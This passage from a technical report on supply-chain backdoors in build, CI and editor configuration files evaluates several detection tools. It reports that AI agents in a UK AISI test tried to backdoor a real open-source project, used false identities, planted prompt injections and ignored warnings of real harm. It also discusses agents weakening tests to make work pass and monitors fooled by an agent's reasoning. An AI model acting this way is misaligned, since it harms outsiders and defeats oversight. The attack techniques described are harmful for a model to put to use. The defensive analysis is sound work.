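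Comparing the old and new versions of a workflow is more informative. A workflow that starts requesting every secret used elsewhere in the repository is unusual, whether or not it contains a known weakness. GitHub can also detect patterns that a single project can't, such as one account adding the same file to hundreds of repositories within minutes. However, a careful attacker could weaken both signals by requesting only one valuable secret in one repository.

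As with Jia Tan, familiar names could have made a suspicion score too low. GhostAction committed its workflows under the names of real maintainers. Megalodon, a May 2026 campaign that targeted 5,561 repositories in six hours, forged identities such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot", according to The Hacker News.

### Editor settings that run a task

Copying a repository to a computer mostly writes files, according to the programming blog CodeNote. The risk increases when a developer opens the folder. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, reads a settings file in the project that can define tasks, such as compiling the code. The option `"runOn": "folderOpen"` starts a task automatically when the folder is opened.

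The editor first asks whether the developer trusts the folder. Trend Micro, a security company, notes that once the developer accepts, the task runs without further action. It runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read many of the files and credentials that the developer can. People who have just copied a project to work on it have an obvious reason to accept.

The GhostAction attackers adopted this method in October 2026. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes the change as a response to GitHub's efforts to stop the malicious workflows from running. The attackers added a program disguised as a font file to 94 repositories, along with a task that started it automatically. According to 三村 (2026), the program stole credentials for Amazon's cloud, GitHub, SSH and AI services. It could remain on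 a developer's machine after the project had removed the malicious workflow.

The disguise resembles the one in XZ but is easier to check. Fonts have a standard format, so a program can try to read each font in a repository and report any that fail. This kind of check doesn't help with a deliberately damaged test file, which is supposed to fail.

Malicious packages can contain such tasks too. JFrog's *Hijacked npm Packages Use Novel VSCode Autorun and Blockchain Dead Drops* describes a hijacked package, html-to-gutenberg, that contained a fake font and a hidden task named after a common code checker. The task ran only if somebody opened the package's own folder in the editor, not a project that used the package, so the method seems better suited to catching people who inspect a package than those who install it.

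Settings for AI coding assistants carry the same risk. In June 2026 an attacker used a compromised account to add a commit to durabletask, a Microsoft project. The commit's title described a change to the code, but Halting Problems, a security blog, reports that the code's behavior didn't change. The commit added an automatic editor task and configuration files that made several coding assistants run a credential stealer. Its title also contained a standard marker that tells CI servers to skip their run, so checks that depended on CI might never have started. Microsoft and GitHub responded within minutes and disabled 73 repositories.

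A reviewer or an automated check could have noticed that the title described a code change but the commit contained only settings. Developers can also protect themselves by turning off automatic tasks, as the threat-intelligence service OpenSourceMalware recommends. This stops the editor from starting the task, but a coding assistant that reads its own configuration file needs a separate restriction.

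## Tools that check the build instead of the application

Researchers have proposed several checks that could expose a malicious build script: limiting which files each build step may read, analyzing the scripts without running them, scoring repositories for places where malicious code could hide, and comparing a compiled program with its previous version. In published tests, only limiting file access and comparing versions have flagged a real backdoor, and both flagged the one in XZ.

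### Phase isolation and Foreman

Pappas and Gazzillo propose phase isolation, a rule that each phase of a build, such as configuring or compiling, may access only what it needs. In their design for XZ, a sandbox stops the configure phase from reading the test files. If that check fails, another stops the compile phase from reading them.

Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python and does less than this. Its input is a hand-written file listing the command for each phase and the folders the phase must not touch. Foreman records when each file was last read, runs the phase, and checks the times again. It logs a warning if a forbidden file has a newer time.

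For XZ, the researchers wrote one rule that barred the compile phase from accessing the folder of test files. When they built the compromised version, Foreman flagged only the two fixtures that contained the malicious code. The rule is a natural one for any C project, but the researchers chose it knowing where the attack was.

| | Proposed design | Foreman as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Configure phase | May not read test files | No restriction |
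| Compile phase | May not read test files | May not read test files |
| Response to a violation | A sandbox blocks the access | A warning after the phase has finished |
| Source of the rules | Tools infer most of them from the project | A person writes them |
| What it watches | Files, environment variables, commands and system calls | File access times |

The first row matters most. Pappas and Gazzillo report that restricting the configure phase as well would have caused dozens of false alarms, because that phase reads XZ's test files. However, they ran the test on the compromised release, in which the altered macro searched the project's files for a marker. The attack may therefore have caused many of those reads, in which case the alarms would have been correct. Running Foreman on a clean release would show whether false alarms rule out half of their design, but the paper reports no such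 run.

Relying on access times is also fragile. To save disk writes, Linux by default can go up to a day without updating the access time of an unchanged file that has already been read. If the configure phase has just read a fixture, Foreman could miss the compile phase reading it again. A tester can avoid this by changing this default or by recording system calls directly.

Pappas and Gazzillo argue that a full phase isolation checker should also catch attacks like the one on SolarWinds and the theft of credentials during tests. The argument about SolarWinds is weak because the implant was a separate program, not a build phase, and the intruders could have tampered with a checker on the same server. Catching credential theft is more plausible, but they propose to monitor environment variables, where CI jobs often keep their secrets, by listing them before and after each phase. This would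 reveal changes to the variables but miss a test that only reads them. Tracing system calls would be more useful, since it would show the network connection used to send the secret out.

Foreman has no measured false-alarm rate, because its only published test is on one release of one project. The researchers plan to build a benchmark of safe and compromised projects. They also warn that a mistake in the hand-written rules could make the tool miss an attack. A complete checker would also have to follow data between phases, because configure scripts legitimately write files that the compile phase reads.

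### Analyzing scripts without running them

Tools can usefully check some properties of build scripts, even though the scripts have a reputation for being impossible to analyze. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* records the view that call graph analysis, which maps the functions in a program that call one another, will not work on them. *Sources of Inter-package Conflicts in Debian* (2011) gives a more general reason for doubt. A package's install scripts are unrestricted programs that run with full control of the system, so no formal description can capture all of their effects. The same paper points out that this is equally true of the software inside the package. People still find it worthwhile to analyze C programs despite this limit, and the same reasoning applies to build scripts.

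The shell, the language of configure scripts and most CI commands, is harder to analyze than C in some respects. A shell script can assemble its own commands while it runs, depends heavily on the machine's files and settings, and relies on outside programs for most of its work. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, argue that analysis is still feasible if tools address narrower questions separately and monitor the running script where they cannot resolve one.

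In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) defined the standard shell language precisely, in a form that a computer can execute, and built a tool that steps through a script whose inputs are unknown. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* reports on a project that applied symbolic execution to Debian's 28,814 maintainer scripts, which run as root whenever someone installs, updates or removes a package. The project found over 150 violations of Debian's policy. Package maintainers have since fixed more than two-thirds of them, according to *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian*.

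The strongest results so far come from SaSh, a symbolic executor presented by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. Their main example is an updater for the games service Steam that erased some users' files. The script looked up its own folder, stored the name, and 342 lines later deleted everything in that folder. If the lookup failed, the stored name was empty and the script deleted everything that the user had permission to delete. SaSh finds the mistake as follows:

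1. It treats the folder name as an unknown and follows two paths, one where the lookup succeeds and one where it fails.
2. On the failure path, it records that the stored name is empty.
3. At the delete command, it consults a hand-written description of what the command does.
4. It asks a constraint solver whether the deleted files could include critical ones. On the failure path they do, so SaSh prints a warning.

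In 61 real scripts with 116 known bugs, SaSh found 115 of the bugs within a minute per script and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, found 42. ShellCheck looks for suspicious patterns in the text. When the researchers rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs without changing their behavior, it found none of them, while SaSh still found all 42.

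The score of 115 out of 116 is probably inflated, because the researchers derived SaSh's bug categories partly from the same scripts. Its results on unfamiliar code are better evidence. It found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including 15 in build scripts for the P4 compiler and several in the CI scripts of PyTorch and Kubernetes. Maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

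All of these were accidents, and several of SaSh's simplifications suit accidents better than attacks:

| Part of a script | How SaSh treats it |
|---|---|
| Files | Tracks whether each one exists and whether the script has read it, but not its contents |
| Outside commands | Uses a hand-written description, or assumes no effect if there is none |
| Text that the script runs as code | Analyzes it only if the exact text is known in advance |
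| Loops | Follows three rounds by default, unless the list of items is fixed |
| Code that runs when a signal arrives | Ignores it |

The XZ macro decoded part of a test file and ran the result. SaSh doesn't model file contents, so it could not predict what the result would do. It could perhaps warn that a script runs text of unknown origin, but ordinary configure scripts also assemble and run commands, so such warnings would often be false alarms.

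SaSh also has no rules against stealing a token or linking an unexpected file, though researchers could add them. Since SaSh already tracks which files a script reads, it might be able to check a simple form of phase isolation before anyone runs the build, but nobody has published a test of this.

Tools for other build languages are narrower in scope. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) describes SYMake, which works out how the files in a Makefile depend on one another. The tool in *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (2026) reads the build files of Linux, PHP and FFmpeg to find which settings make a given source file part of the program. It reports failure if the build files don't mention the source file in one of the expected ways. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) mentions ABash, an analyzer for the Bash shell that found real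 bugs but may miss others and give false warnings.

Tools can therefore analyze build scripts for many kinds of accidental bug. Whether they can detect deliberate attacks is largely untested, and doing so is nearly impossible when a script takes its commands from a data file.

### Scoring repositories for binary test files

Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, treat binary test files, the hiding place in the XZ attack, as a warning sign. Their tool collects a repository's files and history and produces a risk score between 0 and 1:

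$$R = 0.3\,D + 0.2\,P + 0.3\,Q + 0.2\,C$$

Here $D$ measures how much other software depends on the project, $P$ how easily the project could conceal malicious code, $Q$ how weak its review and promotion practices are, and $C$ how risky its CI setup is. To calculate $P$, the tool lists the binary files and uses a language model to classify each one by its path as part of the tests, the documentation, the code or something else. The model isn't given the files' contents, so a small picture and an encrypted backdoor in the same test folder would count equally.

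The researchers scored 66 important Debian packages that have public GitHub repositories. XZ got the maximum score of 1.0 for binary files in tests and 0.88 for its total number of binary files. But 23 of the 66 packages (34.85%) also rated as high-risk for binary test files, and nine rated as high-risk for concealment as a whole.

If the test-file indicator flags every backdoored project and about a third of harmless ones, a positive result roughly triples the odds of a backdoor. A project that started with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one would then have a chance of about 3 in 10,000. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the assumption that the indicator flags every backdoored project is based only on XZ, and the researchers designed the framework with XZ in mind. They did not test it on other projects known to have contained backdoors.

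In stability tests, small random changes to the weights barely affected the order of the projects, and neither did replacing the original language model, GPT-4o, with newer ones. This shows that the score is repeatable, but not that it can distinguish compromised projects from safe ones.

The score also describes a whole project. It could help an auditor decide which projects to examine, but it cannot identify the commit that adds a malicious file. XZ's test folder was full of binary files long before Jia Tan arrived, so this indicator would have looked the same the day before the attack.

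One component does look at individual changes. It uses a language model to compare the title and description of each pull request (a proposed change) with the list of files it changes, and to note whether somebody approved it suspiciously fast. This might have caught something like the misleadingly titled durabletask commit. However, the component accounts for less than 2% of the total score, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy. The component would also have missed Jia Tan's direct commits to the repository, though the framework separately counts how often people bypass pull requests.

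### Comparing compiled versions with language models

The last approach ignores the build and examines what comes out of it. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, compare the compiled program before and after an update:

1. A tool called Ghidriff translates both programs into approximate C code, matches their functions, and lists those that are new, changed or deleted.
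2. A language model summarizes each of these functions, starting with the ones that call no others on the list, so that it can use their summaries when it reaches their callers.
3. The model rates how sensitive each function is.
4. The model reads the summaries of the five or ten highest-rated functions and decides whether the update fits the project's purpose or looks malicious.

The rating has five parts, each of which the model marks as none, low, medium or high. Behavior ($B$) and resources ($R$) cover what the function does and what it touches. The other three cover possible harm to confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$). The score is

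$$5.3\,[1-(1-B)(1-R)] + 6.1\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

or zero if the function can do no harm of the last three kinds. Suppose that a function sends a password file over the network. If the model marks $B$, $R$ and $C$ as high (0.6, 0.6 and 0.56) and the rest as none, the score is 5.3 × 0.84 + 6.1 × 0.56, or 7.9 out of 10 after rounding up. In the tests, malicious functions typically scored about three points above harmless ones when GPT-5 mini did the rating.

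Unlike fuzzing, this method doesn't have to trigger the backdoor, so the signature check in XZ doesn't hinder it. Kokkonis and colleagues say Lily would probably have prevented three past incidents, but XZ is not one of them.

Udeshi and colleagues compared version 5.6.0 of liblzma with a clean version, 5.4.7. The two differed in 79 functions, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ranked malicious ones among the five most sensitive. The final verdicts varied:

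| Model that wrote the summaries | GPT-5's verdict | GPT-5 mini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

GPT-5 mini's summaries therefore contained enough evidence, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. This is a promising result from a single case study, which had no clean update of liblzma as a control. GPT-5 came out more than a year after the attack, so its training data may have included public analyses of the backdoor.

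For the larger main benchmark, the researchers took 98 updates of six programs, such as the compression tool gzip, and made three malicious copies of each by adding ransomware, a remote-control program or a bot that floods other machines with traffic. With its best settings, GPT-5 mini caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

The 98% would not hold in practice, because three-quarters of the updates in the benchmark were malicious. The overall figures imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, while the separate figures for the six programs imply eight or nine. If one in 10,000 real updates were malicious, those rates would produce roughly 600 to 1,400 false alarms for each attack found. The full GPT-5, which did best on XZ, has no measured false-alarm rate because the researchers didn't run it on the benchmark due to the cost.

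Newer tests are mostly harder, because the model gets a single program with no earlier version to compare it with. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted fairly obvious backdoors in network software and gave AI agents professional analysis tools to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Across all models tested, agents falsely reported a backdoor in 28% of runs on clean programs.

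In one case Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that ran commands from a network packet, but treated it as the program's normal way of running scripts without checking where the commands came from. A comparison with the previous version might have prevented the mistake by showing that the code was new.

A later results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists a version of GPT-5.2 that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2's lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, and demonstrating that would take about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026) still found that AI agents were much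 weaker at analyzing compiled programs than source code. Models have improved quickly since most of these tests, so current detection rates may be higher.

Even with better models, the method would miss harm to the build machine, because a script that only steals a token leaves the list of changed functions empty. The method might do better with missing protections, such as the XZ sandbox, because Ghidriff also lists deleted functions. However, the published tests cover only added malware.

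### Which files each approach covers

In this table, "argued" means that the approach should work in principle but has no published test on that type of file.

| Supporting file | Phase isolation | Script analysis | Repository score | Comparison of compiled versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build script | Tested on XZ | Tested on accidental bugs | Not covered | Tested on XZ and planted malware |
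| Test fixture | Tested on XZ | Not covered | Tested, but flags a third of projects | Tested on XZ, where the code reached the program |
| Generated file | Tested on XZ's altered Makefile | Argued for configure scripts | Not covered | Tested on XZ |
| Dependency manifest | Argued for install scripts | Tested on Debian's install scripts, for policy violations | Checks only whether automatic updates are on | Argued, if the package's code ends up in the program |
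| CI workflow | Argued | Tested on accidental bugs in CI scripts | Counts risky actions, but not tested on attacks | Argued, if the workflow alters the program |
| Tool configuration | Not covered | Argued for settings that run shell commands | Not covered | Not covered |

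## How AI coding agents change build, test and configuration files

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files, run commands and propose changes with little supervision. Researchers have counted how often agents change continuous integration (CI) configuration, how often projects accept those changes and how often the resulting CI runs succeed. These figures measure ordinary quality and provide little evidence about whether changes are malicious.

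### How often agents change supporting files

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 33,580 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub. Of these, 2,383 (7.1%) changed CI configuration, nearly always a GitHub Actions workflow.

According to the paper's counts, 3.25% of agents' file changes went to files in YAML, a text format used for CI workflows and many other settings. About a third of those changes, or 1.1% of all file changes, involved CI configuration. The abstract, however, describes 3.25% as the share that went to CI files. A project that scores whole pull requests needs the 7.1% figure instead.

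In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) looked for pull requests that change both application code and deployment files, which include CI workflows, container definitions and descriptions of servers. Their two datasets contain 24,425 agent pull requests in total, all opened in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August.

| What the agent's pull request changed | Share of agent pull requests | Study |
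|---|---|---|
| CI configuration, with or without other files | 7.1% | Ghaleb |
| Application code and deployment files together | 4.48% to 4.55% | Soualhi and Suleiman |
| Neither application code nor deployment files | 17.70% to 25.41% | Soualhi and Suleiman |

The last row combines documentation, lockfiles and, by the study's definition, pull requests that change only tests. Dependency manifests count as application configuration in some folders and as maintenance in others. The table therefore gives no separate base rate for manifests, tests or build scripts. A lockfile edit that pointed to a malicious package would count as routine maintenance.

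All of these figures describe agents from 2025. Newer agents can take on longer tasks, which may involve more supporting files.

### What merge and success rates cannot show

Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.80% of the others. This might suggest that maintainers are slightly warier of CI changes, but Ghaleb's results for individual agents don't fit that explanation well:

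| Agent | Merged, with CI changes | Merged, without CI changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| GitHub Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% |

For three of the five agents, projects merged CI changes more often than other changes. The overall merge rate is nevertheless lower for CI changes, probably because Codex, whose work projects accept most often, made a smaller share of them than of the other changes.

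CI runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed a GitHub workflow and 74.87% when it didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code, and that most "may not need extra scrutiny". That advice is reasonable for accidental breakage but not for backdoors, because a workflow that steals a password and then runs the tests properly counts as a success. A well-hidden backdoor would also raise the merge rate, since a merge means only that somebody accepted the change.

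The rates are also too coarse to reveal a few bad changes. Suppose ten of the 2,383 CI changes were backdoors and projects merged all ten. Excluding them would lower the merge rate from 67.77% to 67.64%, a difference far smaller than the figure's statistical uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. Even if an expert read all 2,383 changes and correctly found nothing malicious, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of malicious changes above about 1 in 800.

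Counting later bugs is a more direct measure of code quality. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, researchers usually identify such changes by tracing a bug fix back to the code it corrected, which would miss a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

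### Changes that nobody reviews

Human reviewers can catch what these statistics miss, but many agent changes don't get an outside review. Soualhi and Suleiman found that between 43.1% and 56.2% of the pull requests in which agents changed both application code and deployment files were merged without one, typically in about half an hour. Those that were reviewed took a median of 15.59 hours to merge in one dataset and 49.80 hours in the other.

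Some of the unreviewed changes probably came from maintainers who were directing an agent in their own project and had already looked at its work. This can explain at most part of the gap, because among contributors without write access to the repository, the odds of human review were still 63.7% lower for agents' changes than for people's. For example, if people's changes had a 73% chance of review, agents' changes would have about a 50% chance.

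The study includes only merged pull requests, so it cannot show how often reviewers stop harmful changes.

### Three causes of a harmful change

Suppose an agent working on the date library removes the step of the CI workflow that runs a memory checker. There are at least three possible causes:

1. **The agent chose to do it.** Nobody asked for the edit, and the agent made it in pursuit of some aim of its own or by a method that its users had not approved.
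2. **Somebody steered the agent.** An outsider planted instructions in something the agent read, such as a comment, a web page or a configuration file. This is called prompt injection.
3. **The check stood in the way.** The memory checker was reporting a fault, and removing it made the task appear done.

The edit to the workflow could be identical in all three cases, so a suspicion score based only on the changed lines could not distinguish them. An investigator would need a record of what the agent read and ran:

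| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | No planted text or failing check explains the edit, or the agent's recorded reasoning describes another aim |
| Planted instructions | The agent read text asking for the edit, and doesn't make the edit when it repeats the task without that text |
| Making the task appear done | The check was failing before the edit, and the fault is still there |

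The causes can overlap. An agent that attacks a stranger's project to finish its assigned task chose that method itself, but its motive resembles that of an agent that deletes a failing test.

Only the first two causes could involve a backdoor in the sense used here, since nobody deletes a failing test to give someone hidden access. The third can still do serious damage, because the deleted test might have caught somebody else's backdoor.

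### Edits that make a check pass

Suppose the date library wrongly accepts 30 February, the date in its test fixture, and somebody asks an agent to make all the tests pass. The CI server would report success if the agent corrected the program, but also if it deleted the fixture, changed the test to expect the date to be accepted, or edited the CI workflow so that a failed test no longer fails the run.

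Soualhi and Suleiman describe the last possibility as circular verification, because the change alters the process that is supposed to verify it. Running the old tests and the old workflow on the new code avoids this problem. But a failure does not prove cheating, because honest changes often require new tests. For example, if the library deliberately begins to accept two-digit years, a test that checks that it rejects them has to change.

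In Ghaleb's study, Copilot's runs succeeded 74.75% of the time when it changed a workflow and 68.77% when it didn't, and Cursor and Devin showed smaller gains. Ghaleb suggests that agents may take more care over CI changes, test them more thoroughly or make simpler ones. The success rates may also be higher because some of the edits removed or loosened a failing check.

Neither study shows how often agents weaken tests or CI configuration, because both sorted files by name or location and not by the effect of each edit. Agents in Ghaleb's sample changed CI configuration in 7.1% of their pull requests, so they weakened it in at most 7.1%. The true share may be far lower, and this limit doesn't cover edits to test files. Researchers could measure the problem directly by taking the pull requests in which an agent changed both a program and its tests, running the earlier tests on the new program,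 and having people judge each failure.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an AI agent taking part in a hacking exercise tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, though no one had told it to attack the project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the exercise.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, with seven models, of an exercise in which agents were asked to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

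The 21% and 3% figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI had not established that the two were tested under matching conditions. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

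The most serious attempt began when an agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise. It found a developer's repository whose name happened to match the exercise's theme, and this led it to a second developer. Neither developer had any connection to the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulated network would automatically install updates to software that one of them maintained, so a backdoor in that software would give the agent access to the machine.

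The agent then opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. It tried to conceal the code's purpose and used false identities to make the change look trustworthy. A member of the public examined the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, and the project's human maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

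According to The Hacker News, merging the change would have compromised the project's developers (build-machine harm) and, through its release workflow, anyone who later downloaded the installers (shipped harm). This doesn't show which type of file held the code, because malicious application code can also run on developers' machines. The incident is evidence that an agent may attempt a supply-chain attack, but not that agents prefer to use build scripts or test fixtures for one.

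The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most that the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within its intended scope. AISI does not think the prompt fully explains the agents' behaviour, because they sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people, since AISI had not previously thought this necessary.

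The bug fix worked, so a reviewer who tested only whether the pull request fixed the bug would have had a reason to accept it. A suspicion score that was reduced for useful code would have been wrongly lowered for the same reason.

The base rates also don't account for agents that use false identities. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues recognize agents' work by signs such as a branch name beginning with "codex/", a bot account or a line crediting Claude as co-author. An agent posing as a person leaves none of these signs, so the study would have counted its pull request as human. Any rule that checks only changes labeled as AI-written would miss it for the same reason.

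AISI reports that the agent also attempted prompt injection by planting hidden instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to read and follow them. The human attacker in the durabletask case targeted coding assistants too, through their configuration files.

### What the October follow-ups found

AISI and Anthropic both published further investigations on 23 October 2026. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the model's behavior severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions.

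*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, for AISI, 2026) describes a replay of the attack in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, the software running an agent periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

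When asked directly, with about four or more of the added statements present, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It then attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for some it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

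Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One of its most common reasons was that the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. The model took the file as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project as a target, but many real developers use such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesize that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it finish the task, though they had no access to details of the model's training. If they are right, the incident belongs under the first cause only in that the agent chose its own methods, and it is not good evidence that the model had a separate long-term aim.

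They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether other models would go as far. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
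| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates for Anthropic's later models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate could be too high, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it believed the targets were real. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room before the exercise ended, so longer runs might have produced more attempts.

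A model can also have zero attacks because it lacked an opportunity. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier.

These percentages come from models that were trying to solve hacking challenges. Many had already failed by the approved route, and the researchers had switched off the cyber filters. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often coding agents plant backdoors in everyday work, such as updating a lockfile, where an agent usually has no reason to attack anyone.

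The follow-up weakens the case for one possible safeguard, a second program that reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm if it describes something harmful. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of a change can make the same mistake as the agent, so it also needs independent evidence, such as which files the agent changed and which machines it contacted.

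## Suspicion scores when the costly test cannot see the change

A suspicion score helps a project choose which changes to check, but a high score doesn't make the check better at finding what is wrong with them. If a project sends its most suspicious build scripts to a fuzzer, it spends computing time, learns nothing about the scripts, and may then trust them more than before.

### What a check is worth

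Let $s$ be the suspicion score, read as the probability that a change is malicious, and $d$ the detection probability. Let $L$ be the loss that the project avoids by catching a malicious change in time, and $c$ the price of the check. (In the earlier formula for fuzzing, $c$ recorded whether the fuzz target exercised the file.) The check catches an attack with probability $s \cdot d$, so on average it is worth

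$$V = s \cdot d \cdot L - c$$

Suppose that a missed attack costs $10,000:

| Change and check | $d$ | Value at $s$ = 2% | Value at $s$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code, fuzzing at $20 | 0.87 | $154 | $4,330 |
| Build script, fuzzing at $20 | 0 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Build script, build inspection at $25 | 0.6 | $95 | $2,975 |

The 0.87 is ROSA's success rate on backdoors in application code. "Build inspection" means any check that analyzes the scripts or watches what the build reads and writes. Its 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody has measured such a check on a range of attacks.

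A higher score $s$ makes a useful check more valuable, but fuzzing the build script loses $20 whatever the score. A project should rank each pair of change and check by $s \cdot d \cdot L / c$, rather than rank changes by $s$ alone. The price $c$ should include the time people spend on false alarms, which for ROSA is about 14 minutes per run.

### What a clean result proves

Take 10,000 application changes that each have a 2% chance of being malicious, so that about 200 are. Fuzzing with $d$ = 0.87 catches 174 of them and misses 26. If it raises no false alarms, 9,826 changes pass, and the 26 bad ones are 0.26% of those. In general, suspicion after a clean result is

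$$s' = \frac{s(1-d)}{1-s \cdot d}$$

| What the change touches | $d$ for fuzzing | Suspicion before | Suspicion after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | 0.87 | 2% | 0.26% |
| Both, with malicious logic equally likely in either | 0.435 | 2% | 1.14% |
| Build script only | 0 | 2% | 2% |

A clean fuzzing run must therefore not clear a build script, and it does little to clear a mixed change. If 100 of the 200 attacks were in C files and 100 in build scripts, fuzzing would miss 13 of the attacks in C files and all 100 in build scripts, so 88% of the remaining suspicion would concern the build script. A project that records only "passed fuzzing" does not keep track of where that suspicion lies.

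Repeating the test helps less than the formula implies, because a backdoor missed once is more likely than average to be missed again. Applying the formula twice to application code gives 0.03%, but that assumes the two runs miss backdoors independently. ROSA missed the backdoor in the Belkin web server in all ten runs with standard starting inputs.

### Dividing a budget of $4,000

In this illustrative example, a project receives 1,000 changes, 71 to supporting files and 929 to application code. The 71 is based on the share of agent pull requests that Ghaleb found had changed CI configuration. That share is probably too low for supporting files as a whole because it leaves out manifests, fixtures and most build scripts. The prices and detection probabilities come from the first table, and every change starts with the same score.

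If the project spends everything on fuzzing:

1. $4,000 pays for 200 runs at $20 each.
2. Those runs cover 200 of the 929 application changes, or 21.5%.
3. The project detects 21.5% × 0.87 = 18.7% of malicious application changes, and no malicious changes to supporting files.

The project could instead aim to detect the same share, $D$, of both types:

1. For application code, it must fuzz a share $D/0.87$ of 929 changes, which costs 929 × $20 × $D$/0.87, or about $21,356 × $D$.
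2. For supporting files, it must inspect a share $D/0.6$ of 71 changes, which costs 71 × $25 × $D$/0.6, or about $2,958 × $D$.
3. Together these cost $24,315 × $D$. Setting that equal to $4,000 gives $D$ = 16.5%.

This plan pays for about 176 fuzzing runs and 19 or 20 inspections. The next table compares it with a project where supporting files make up 30% of changes:

| | 71 supporting changes | 300 supporting changes |
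|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing only: malicious application changes detected | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Fuzzing only: malicious supporting changes detected | 0% | 0% |
| Equal detection: both types | 16.5% | 14.0% |
| Equal detection: fuzzing runs and inspections | 176 and 19–20 | 113 and 70 |

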